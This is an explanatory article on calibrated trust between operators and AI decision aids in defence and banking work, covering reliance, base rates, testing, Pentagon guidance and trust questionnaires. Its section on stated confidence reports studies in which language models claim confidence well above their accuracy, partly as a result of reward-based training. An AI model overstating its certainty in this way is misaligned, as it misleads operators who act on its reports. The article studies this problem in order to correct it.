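# Trust between human operators and AI systems in defence and enterprise work: how it is built and measured

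## Trust, reliance and the right amount of each

Trust in automation is a research subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The problem is how a person should decide whether to act on a machine's output when it is usually, but not always, right. Older studies dealt with process plants, ships and aircraft cockpits. The same problem now arises wherever software advises people at work, in both armed forces and companies.

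An operator is someone who uses an AI system's output in a task and can accept, check or reject it. The system is a decision aid, meaning anything that recommends, ranks, classifies, drafts or acts subject to a person's judgment. Two invented operators serve as examples. One is an intelligence analyst who searches aerial images for military vehicles with an image classifier, a program that draws a box around anything it scores as a vehicle. The other is a reviewer in a bank's fraud department, where a system scores every payment and flags the suspicious ones, and the reviewer decides which of those to block and which to release.

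### Attitude, behaviour and capability

In ordinary speech "trust" can mean what a person feels about a machine, what the person does with it, or what the machine deserves. Most researchers now distinguish these, largely in terms from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is what the operator does, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, describes as behaviour that follows from the system's advice. An observer can count such behaviour, but can only ask about an attitude or infer it. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs the task under the conditions of use, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

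Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which Lee and See call the most widely used definition. Other writers equate trust with the state of depending on someone. Lee and See object that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so intention and circumstances can affect whether trust leads to reliance.

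Suppose the fraud reviewer has little trust in the scoring system because she has seen it miss obvious cases, but she has nine hundred payments to clear by five o'clock. She releases every unflagged payment without reading it, so she relies on the system almost completely despite her low trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical papers, notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) treats such "reliance without trust" as a sign that trust and reliance are separate.

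Conversely, the analyst may think the classifier is excellent and still search every image himself, because his unit requires it, or because checking one takes four seconds and a mistake could kill people. Lee and See also describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it, but has no time to set it up.

Trustworthiness can also change on its own. Suppose it snows and a classifier's training images contained no snow. Its accuracy drops overnight, but the analyst's attitude toward it and habits in using it stay the same.

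People's stated views of a system also do not determine how they will use it. Lee and See cite 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to neglect the automated aid.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and predictability. Process is how the system works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. The analyst might trust his classifier because it found forty of the last forty-two trucks, because he knows it works from outlines, which are clear in open desert, or because its makers designed it for this sensor.

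People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who watches a system long enough forms an idea of how it works, and one who knows what its designers intended guesses how it performs. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust based on several kinds of information can be robust, while trust based on only one is fragile. That would explain why one operator keeps trusting a system after an error that makes another give up on it.

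People can trust a machine before they have seen how well it performs. Muir, an early researcher on the subject, had expected people to begin by observing a machine's predictability and to develop something like faith in it only later. In an experiment she and Moray published in 1996, faith came first. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose but had barely seen it run. Anyone who receives a new decision aid at work is in much the same position, having been briefed on it but not yet seen how it performs.

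The history also depends on use, because an operator who distrusts a system leaves it switched off, sees nothing of its performance and so has no reason to reconsider. Lee and See expect this problem to be worst with automation that takes actions, such as a pump controller, because its behaviour is visible only while it runs. The analyst, by contrast, can see the classifier's boxes even on days when he ignores them.

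### Matching trust to the system

Lee and See use three properties to judge whether trust is appropriate. Calibration is the match between trust and capability; trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is high, a large change in capability produces a large change in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right part of the system at the right moment.

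Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose the classifier's boxes are right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in haze, and half the boxes fall on hazy images. For simplicity, we can measure an analyst's trust as the percentage of boxes he expects to be correct. He expects 79 per cent in clear weather and 76 per cent in haze. His average, 77.5, is exactly right, but he trusts the boxes too little in clear weather and too much in haze. His trust has poor resolution because it falls only three points when the classifier's accuracy falls 35. A colleague who expects 85 and 50 per cent has good resolution but poor calibration, because her trust falls by the full 35 points but is ten points too low in both conditions.

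Functional specificity means that a person trusts each function and mode of a system separately. The fraud reviewer needs to do this to a high degree. In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 of these along with 1 per cent of the honest payments. There are then 90 true flags and 999 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. Among the 98,911 payments without a flag, only ten are fraudulent. A reviewer with one general level of trust in the system will therefore badly misjudge either the flagged payments or the unflagged ones.

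Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability, rather than only long-run changes. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay. The operator's trust still matches how capable the system was before a software update or a change in the weather.

Calibrated trust in the full sense therefore matches the system's trustworthiness and changes with it across conditions. Writers use the label inconsistently, so Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) also had to cover "appropriate", "warranted" and "justified" trust in their systematic review.

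### Misuse, disuse and the habits behind them

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and Honeywell. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. Both terms soon appeared in military research, including *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory.

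Parasuraman and Riley also say that designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result. The operator is then left with whatever the machine does not do. The two researchers argue that such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This matters when assigning blame, because an operator who relies too heavily on the system may be doing the only thing the job permits.

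Misuse and disuse describe ways of working, but for single decisions researchers use narrower definitions, such as those in *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a paper on large language models as decision aids. They apply to the reviewer's flags as follows.

| | The reviewer follows the flag | The reviewer rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The flag is right | Appropriate reliance: she blocks a fraud | Under-reliance: she releases a fraud |
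| The flag is wrong | Over-reliance: she blocks an honest customer's payment | Appropriate reliance: she releases an honest payment |

The table classifies each decision by its outcome, which the operator does not know in advance. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and a check takes an hour, an operator who never checks will over-rely once in a hundred cases and may still be working sensibly. Lee and See grant that relying on imperfect automation can be the right policy even though it produces some wrong outcomes. Raees and Papangelis are stricter. They hold that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, and that appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Which view suits an organisation depends mostly on how much effort a check takes and how serious an error would be. The looser view may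 be enough for a fraud department, but an analyst whose boxes may become targets needs the stricter one.

Several habits of mind produce these errors, and their names overlap. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, as when the analyst misses a vehicle because the classifier drew no box, and errors of commission, as when the reviewer blocks a payment because the system flagged it, even though the customer's file explains it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

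Complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been reliable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, reports that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. These findings are evidence against attributing complacency to just laziness or inexperience.

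Algorithm aversion is a form of under-reliance in which people reject a system's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which Liu, Fuld and Wickens gave people automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. The participants were still more confident in themselves than in the automation.

Neglect can also have causes other than aversion. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace the false alarms to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the event is. In the payment system above, eleven in every twelve flags are false, and a reviewer who has learned this may start to dismiss flags unread, including the ninety that mark real frauds. She is right to doubt any single flag, but she finds one fraud for about every twelve flags she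 checks, so checking pays if an average fraud costs more than twelve checks. Even with calibrated trust, she needs to know these costs to decide whether to check a flag.

### Why "more trust" is the wrong goal

Lee and See's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," but organisations that introduce AI often speak of building trust as if more were always better. In *Trusted Partners*, a study of military AI from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) write that too little trust in capable technology wastes time and leaves good systems idle, while too much trust in limited or untested technology leads to over-reliance.

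A general rise in trust can reduce some errors while increasing others. Suppose the vehicle classifier draws 1,000 boxes, 900 of them correct, and an analyst accepts 80 per cent of them but cannot tell the correct boxes from the false ones. He rejects 180 correct boxes and accepts 80 false ones. If a campaign to build trust persuades him to accept 95 per cent, he rejects only 45 correct boxes and accepts 95 false ones, so his total errors fall from 260 to 140. Critics of building trust sometimes miss that, with a good system and a wary workforce, more trust can mean fewer mistakes. But the analyst is no better at spotting a false box. He misses 135 fewer vehicles and accepts 15 more false boxes, and if a false box can lead to a strike on a farmer's truck, that change may do far more harm than good. With a classifier that is right half the time, the same campaign would add as many errors as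 it removed.

Design choices can also raise trust without changing how the system works. Lee and See report studies of websites in which cool colours, a balanced layout and real photographs increased trust, although such features have no obvious link to what a system can do. An organisation that measures success by rising trust could therefore succeed by changing only the system's appearance.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

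Some people reject the word "trust" for machines. They argue that trust between people includes a belief in the other's goodwill and the possibility of betrayal. A payment-scoring system can fail the reviewer, but it has no motives and cannot betray her. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports this position and cites a stronger version from Joanna Bryson. She argued in 2018 that there is no need to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and people can answer for its failures. The paper still uses the word "trust", to mean positive expectations of how the system will behave, with no assumption about its motives. It also notes that governments already speak of "trustworthy AI".

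Lee and See had already answered the objection about motives in 2004. They concede that automation has no intentions, and that loyalty and benevolence, which are central to trust between people, don't apply well to machines. But they argue that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially when the machines talk.

Another proposal is to measure only reliance and leave out the attitude of trust. Reliance is behaviour, which anyone can observe and which produces the outcome. Raees and Papangelis also conclude from recent experiments that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. The argument for still measuring trust is that the same behaviour can have different causes. The reviewer who races the cut-off and a colleague who believes the system is infallible release the same payments unread, but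 only the reviewer would go back to checking if both had more time. Trust has also had some success as a predictor of reliance. Lee and See cite experiments with a pump controller in which a time-series model accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance. Trust is therefore worth measuring as a cause of reliance, but it is a poor substitute for measuring reliance itself.

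In defence, writers also disagree about whether to call AI systems tools or teammates. Konaev and colleagues say the US military wants intelligent machines to be "trusted partners" to its personnel, but in 2021 they judged that existing systems were "still largely tools and not true teammates". *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a 2023 commentary in War on the Rocks, calls AI systems "teammates" throughout, though it warns that people often trust them too much. The argument for the word is that operators and machines increasingly divide a task between them and must anticipate each other. Critics can object that human teammates may behave better because they know others depend on them, while a classifier has no such knowledge.

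An experiment that Lee and See recount suggests that people treat human and automated partners differently. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Participants who believed they had a human partner delegated more readily when they thought they themselves appeared untrustworthy. This did not affect those who worked with the machine, whose decisions followed trust more closely. One explanation is that operators regard responsibility as shared when they work with a person and as entirely their own when they work with a machine. The US Department of Defense's ethics principles for AI, as Konaev and colleagues summarise them, likewise hold humans responsible for the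 development, use and outcomes of AI systems.

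## Finding out what the system can be relied on to do

An organisation needs to know how well a system performs in its operators' work before it can say whether they trust it too much or too little. The supplier's accuracy figure rarely shows this, because it comes from the supplier's test data. The organisation has to define the task and the conditions of use, measure error rates in each condition, test operators and the system together, and report the results in terms operators can use.

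### Testing for the conditions of use

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a drone operator has to stop enemy armoured personnel carriers without knowing how reliably her drone can hit them. The drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the signal, but the carriers are moving fast and throwing up dust, which may prevent it from tracking them. She has used this kind of drone in the field only twice before. She turns on the autonomous mode after hearing that a colleague who steered by hand lost his connection on the final approach. Her own video then cuts out farther from the target than she has ever experienced, and she learns of the hit only because another drone is watching. The agency concludes that an estimate of the drone's ability to track and hit a target in that context would have helped her.

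The first step in producing such an estimate is to define the task narrowly. "Engages vehicles" is too vague to test, while "hits the carrier that the operator confirmed, after the signal is gone" has a clear pass and fail. Testers also have to decide how to classify errors. The European Defence Agency asks whether the drone, after losing its target, would reacquire it or look for another. Testers should count a strike on a different vehicle separately from a plain miss because the consequences are different. The drone in the scenario also cannot distinguish friend from foe, so even a perfect hit rate would not make it safe to use near the operator's own troops.

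The conditions come next, and here they include dust, target speed, light and the distance at which the signal fails. A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions it was designed for. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society plans to cover these domains, along with classes of human-AI error, in a standard for testing people and AI together, according to its *Proposed Standard*.

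Testers then need an error rate for each condition, because a pooled rate mostly reflects whichever condition they tested most. If the drone hits in 480 of 500 trials in clear air and in 10 of 20 in dust, the pooled hit rate is 94 per cent, which would badly mislead an operator working in dust. Even the 50 per cent rate for dust is rough, since with 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Three levels of dust, three speeds, two kinds of light and three distances make 54 combinations, and 20 trials of each would take 1,080 flights. No unit will fly all of those, so testers have to pick the combinations that matter most, simulate some others and mark the rest as unknown.

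A test of the system alone also leaves out the operator. For example, the vehicle classifier might find 90 of 100 vehicles and the analyst, working without it, 85. If he keeps every correct box and searches as carefully as before, together they find between 90 and 100, depending on how far their misses overlap. If he stops searching and also rejects one correct box in ten, they find 81, fewer than he would have found alone. Only a test with analysts using the classifier can show which happens. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing should involve human users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting because AI systems require monitoring and evaluation after deployment.

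### The same detector in two places

Operators still need the test results in a form they can use. Test reports usually give the share of real targets that a detector flags and the share of other items that it flags by mistake. An operator responding to an alert needs to know what share of alerts are correct. That share depends on the base rate, which is how common targets are among the items the detector examines.

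For example, an operator might run a detector on 10,000 items in each of two places. The detector catches 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other items.

| | 1 item in 100 is a target | 30 items in 100 are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 3,000 |
| Real targets flagged | 95 | 2,850 |
| Other items flagged by mistake | 495 | 350 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 95 of 590, about 16% | 2,850 of 3,200, about 89% |
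| Targets among the unflagged items | 5 of 9,410, about 1 in 1,900 | 150 of 6,800, about 1 in 45 |

The detector is the same in both places, so an alert multiplies the odds that an item is a target by 95/5, or 19, in each. Where 1% of items are targets, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 19 to 99, or about 1 to 5. Where 30% are targets, they start at 30 to 70 and rise to about 8 to 1.

So the same system deserves different trust in the two places. Where targets are rare, as with the fraud reviewer's flags, most alerts are false and very few unflagged items are targets. Alerts are usually right where targets are common, but far more of the unflagged items are targets too. Telling operators that the system is 95 per cent accurate would mislead them in both places, even though it is true. Operators who work where targets are rare can act on being told that about one alert in six is a real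 target, as is about one unflagged item in 1,900.

To write that sentence, the organisation needs to know its base rate, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of all items, flagged and unflagged. Many organisations investigate only the alerts, which takes less work, but then they never find out what the detector misses. The estimate also needs updating, because the base rate changes when a unit moves from a quiet valley to the front or a wave of fraud hits a bank. The 95 and 5 per cent may change as well, if the new place has different terrain or the fraudsters have new methods.

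### Whether a stated confidence means anything

Many systems attach a confidence to each output, such as "vehicle, 80 per cent". These confidences are calibrated if about 80 per cent of the outputs marked 80 per cent are right, and likewise at every other level. To check this, a tester takes the outputs for cases with known answers, groups them by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right. If only 140 of 200 outputs marked 90 per cent are right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each group.

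Confidence marks, like trust, need resolution as well as calibration. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and marks every output 80 per cent is calibrated, but its marks do not help an operator tell right outputs from wrong ones. The marks would be more useful if half were 98 per cent and half 62 per cent, and the system was right at those rates. Calibration also depends on the base rate. A detector's 80 per cent mark may be calibrated where 30 items in 100 are targets, but if the same detector is used where 1 item in 100 is a target, only about 9 per cent of the outputs with that mark will be right.

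Language models will state a confidence when asked, but the 2026 studies mostly find it unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. For example, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time but always claims to be certain scores 0.30, while someone who picks among four options at random and always states 25 per cent scores about 0.19.

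*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. Confidence was strongly and positively related to accuracy, and more closely so in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. However, overconfidence varied between sets of questions and grew as questions became harder. Chat models without reasoning also gave their confidence as a multiple of five in 91.4 per cent of cases, against 61.1 per cent for reasoning models, so an operator should not read much into the difference between 85 and 90.

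*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) covers six frontier models on one narrow task, judging an author's age from a written answer. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high score mainly reflected which model had produced it.

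These findings can both be true because confidence can separate easy questions from hard ones across a wide range, yet fail to separate right answers from wrong ones within a single kind of task. Most operators do one kind of work all day, so the narrow result is a warning for them, though one odd task cannot show how common the problem is. An organisation can find out whether it has this problem by running the calibration check on a few hundred of its own cases.

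The way developers train models may be part of the cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained to reproduce example answers tend towards calibrated confidence, while methods that reward a model for its outputs push it towards overconfidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Steering the stated confidence to match this signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through a vendor usually lacks, but such a company can still correct the stated figures using results from its own cases. If outputs marked 90 per cent are right 70 per cent of the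 time, it can tell operators to read 90 as 70, or show them 70 instead.

### Why language models are hard to sum up

A vehicle detector has one task, so a table of error rates by condition can describe it fairly well, but a language model has no fixed list of tasks. The fraud reviewer might ask one to summarise a customer's file, find the date of the last address change, and work out whether that date falls within the bank's 90-day warning period. To her these are three parts of the same job. But the model could be nearly perfect at extracting the date and poor at the calculation, so she needs a separate result for each part.

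*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit that repeated its questions under several versions of the prompt, found that overconfidence also depends on the task and is not a general property of a model. On a hard ten-option exam, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probability they had assigned to their answers while generating them. These were weak models, right on only 16 to 29 per cent of the questions, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best current ones. The pattern may matter more than the size, because the worst cases were those where the model's own probabilities showed real uncertainty but it still stated high confidence, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

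The supplier may also change the model while people are using it. An update can improve overall accuracy and still introduce errors in cases where operators have learned to expect a right answer. For example, a new version that raises the number of right answers from 900 to 920 on an organisation's 1,000 test cases may have fixed 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. The European Defence Agency similarly notes that its drone may behave differently with each new version of the AI, so operators have to adjust their expectations through training. An organisation can limit the damage by keeping a fixed set of its own cases, running them on every new version before release, and telling operators which kinds of case got worse. It also needs a contract under which the supplier announces updates or lets the customer stay on an old version for a while.

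Military testers take a similar view of AI in general. A presentation on Pentagon test guidance from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components and systems. It proposes that testers characterise a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the cases they have run. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, recommends treating testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life instead of as a single event.

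### What Pentagon guidance tells testers to measure

In May 2024 the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2024), published four test frameworks, one each for the AI model, human systems integration (how well a system fits the people who operate it), the model's integration into a larger system, and operational use. Under this division, even if the model scores well, testers must also examine how people use it, because an analyst may reject correct boxes or stop searching.

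The second document is a guidebook from the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched in 2023. The university's account of the centre, *SEI and DoD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, reports that no standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust had yet been established. Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published the guidebook on 11 April 2025. According to a research log, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning.

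The guidebook emphasises both system trustworthiness and operator trust, and testers need to measure both to find a mismatch between them. A bank could make the same comparison for its payment flags, although the guidebook was not written for banks. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, reports that CaTE has collected measures of operator trust from more than 80 soldiers.

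No later document appears to replace either the CaTE guidebook or the 2024 frameworks, but the Pentagon's developmental test office has added two guidebooks, only the second of which came out after CaTE's. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), from February, lists human-systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test during development, partly to avoid expensive rework. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), from September, covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their involvement.

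Formal policy may not yet include what guidance of this kind recommends. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general left out iterative testing and ongoing user feedback (Jamison, 2025, *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*). Its 13 recommendations included formal agreements with end users on how programmes will collect their feedback during development and testing.

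## Measuring what operators say: trust questionnaires

Testing shows how often a system is right, but an organisation also needs to know what its operators expect of the system. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking operators. A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a set of statements, called items, about a system. Each operator rates each item on a fixed range, such as 1 to 7.

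### How researchers build a scale

Scale builders draw candidate items from theory, older questionnaires or interviews, and start with many more than they need. They give these to a large group of people and use factor analysis to see which items belong together, by looking for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain the correlations between answers. Suppose fraud reviewers who find the payment system dependable also find it consistent, but neither answer is related to how well they understand it. The items on dependability and consistency would then share a factor, and the item on understanding would belong to another. An item's loading is roughly its correlation with a factor, and builders usually drop items that load weakly on every factor or strongly on several.

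Several items give a steadier score than one, because slips and misreadings partly cancel out. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of this consistency. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.4, five items give an alpha of 0.77 and twelve give 0.89. But a high alpha does not prove that the items measure trust, since answers to twelve questions about whether reviewers like the screen layout could correlate just as strongly. The scale's developers therefore have to validate it, for example by checking that scores fall when the system gets worse and that they help predict what people do.

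### The Jian scale

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research, according to von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues, comes from a US Air Force project of the 1990s. Researchers usually cite the 2000 journal version, but the original report is *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Earlier questionnaires were based on their designers' theories of trust, whereas Jian and colleagues wanted to start from how people use the word.

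Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged a list of 138 words and wrote descriptions of trust, from which the researchers took more words. Removing ambiguous and unrelated words left 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. The two sets of ratings were almost exact opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension. Thirty more people then judged the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 most relevant words. The researchers used these judgments to sort the words into clusters and wrote one questionnaire item for each of twelve clusters. For example, "cruel" and "harm" became an item about whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome.

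Five of the twelve items express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system." Operators rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

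Jian and colleagues called this a proposed scale and asked others to check whether ratings and reliance fall together as a system gets worse. Researchers have since used it for more than twenty years but have done fairly little testing of that kind. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales point out that the original participants rated single words, while the finished scale consists of full statements. The reviewers found it unclear whether anyone had tested those statements before publication.

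### TOAST and Schaefer's robot scale

Older scales tend to attribute intentions to fairly simple machines. An analyst may not know, for example, how to rate the integrity of a program that draws boxes around trucks. According to a lecture listed in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*, attributing intentions in this way annoyed operators and produced poor data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) to avoid this problem.

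Four of TOAST's nine items cover understanding, which is how well the operator knows the system's capabilities and limits. The other five cover performance, which is how well the operator expects the system to do the job. Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested the questionnaire on military-affiliated and civilian groups in 2020 and found these two factors in both. Scores on each factor also predicted scores on related measures. An organisation can therefore score the two parts separately.

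Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, published in 2016, measures trust in robots and has 40 items, with a short form of 14. For each item, the person estimates what percentage of the time the robot will behave in a certain way, such as following directions or malfunctioning. Researchers reverse the scores for negative items, then average the answers into a score from 0 to 100. A percentage is easier to compare with test results than a rating from 1 to 7, but the average is not an estimate of accuracy because it mixes many kinds of behaviour.

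### Problems with wording and scoring

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the Jian scale skews answers towards positive ratings. An average of 5 on this scale is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a system. Comparing two versions of a system on the same form is safer, since the skew should affect both. The original form also lists all five distrust items first, and earlier items can affect how people read later ones. Randomising the order of items, as Porter and Fealing (2022) did with TOAST in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, at least prevents the same order from affecting everyone.

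Another dispute is whether the Jian scale should give one score or two. Factor analyses by Spain and colleagues in 2008 and by Perrig and colleagues in 2023 found separate but correlated factors for trust and distrust. Wright (2024), of the Army Research Laboratory, also re-analysed trust data with two factors. An analyst who gives every item a 4 has an overall score of 4. A colleague who finds the classifier dependable but worries about the harm it could do might give every item a 6, which produces an overall score of 4.3 because the distrust items are reverse-scored. The overall scores are nearly the same, but separate trust and distrust scores would show that only the colleague has strong views.

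Researchers often change a scale to suit their study, for example by dropping items or replacing "the system" with "the robot". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undo a scale's validation. But general wording has drawbacks too. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, reports pilot results for a newer questionnaire that ties each question to a particular machine and task, which made the answers easier to interpret. Some participants had apparently copied and pasted their responses, so researchers need to check that people are really answering even well-written questions.

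Even a well-validated score does not show whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust. Most compared the ratings of a more reliable system with those of a less reliable one, and counted trust as calibrated if the better system scored higher. If operators give 6.1 out of 7 to a system that is right 90 per cent of the time and 5.6 to one that is right 60 per cent of the time, they have ranked the systems correctly but may still trust the worse one far too much. The ratings cannot show whether they do, because no point on the scale corresponds to being right 60 per cent of the time. None of the 96 was a field study and only a few recruited experts, so they are limited evidence about trained operators at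 work.

### The US Army's questionnaire for soldiers

General scales may also miss what trust means to a soldier next to an armed robot. An Army laboratory tried to write a questionnaire to measure this, as part of the Pentagon's work on calibrated trust through CaTE, the centre that produced the guidebook on testing. Short and colleagues report that the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

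| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Live drone demonstration | 10 | Watched and handled four drone systems and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot | After use |
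| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 of them used a drone | Before and after training, after platoon missions, after company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Ran platoon exercises with a four-legged robot and AI mission planning | Before and after training, after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 trained on an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, after use |

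The researchers wrote the questionnaire with help from experts at West Point, the Army's academy. Soldiers used it to say whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, for actions that could get people killed. These included staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out a kill order without close supervision. The questionnaire combined 1-to-5 ratings, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

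The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the integration event, and extracted four factors. Three made sense, covering whether the device works and follows the mission plan, negligence or danger, and how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust but loaded negatively, as if agreeing with them showed less of what the survey measured. Short and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They also blamed a few confusing or "double-barreled" questions, which ask about two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot shoots well but gives away his position cannot give one answer on whether it provides good cover and stays hidden.

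The three events had 67 participants, which is few for a factor analysis, so a larger sample might produce different factors. Still, the result is useful to anyone writing a local questionnaire. Soldiers and experts had helped shape these questions, which looked relevant to the job, and the problem appeared only when the researchers analysed the answers.

The live-fire event also shows how unpredictable such research can be. The researchers had assigned the drone operators to three groups, each with a different planned success rate for the drone, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could finish a round of practice.

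### When to ask

Ratings taken before training show the expectations operators have formed from rumour, briefings and their general attitude to machines. Asking again after training shows what the instruction changed, and asking after use shows the effect of experience. After a failure, another rating can show whether operators lost trust only in the function that failed or in the whole system. Without the earlier ratings, an organisation cannot tell whether the failure caused low trust or operators already had it before the system arrived.

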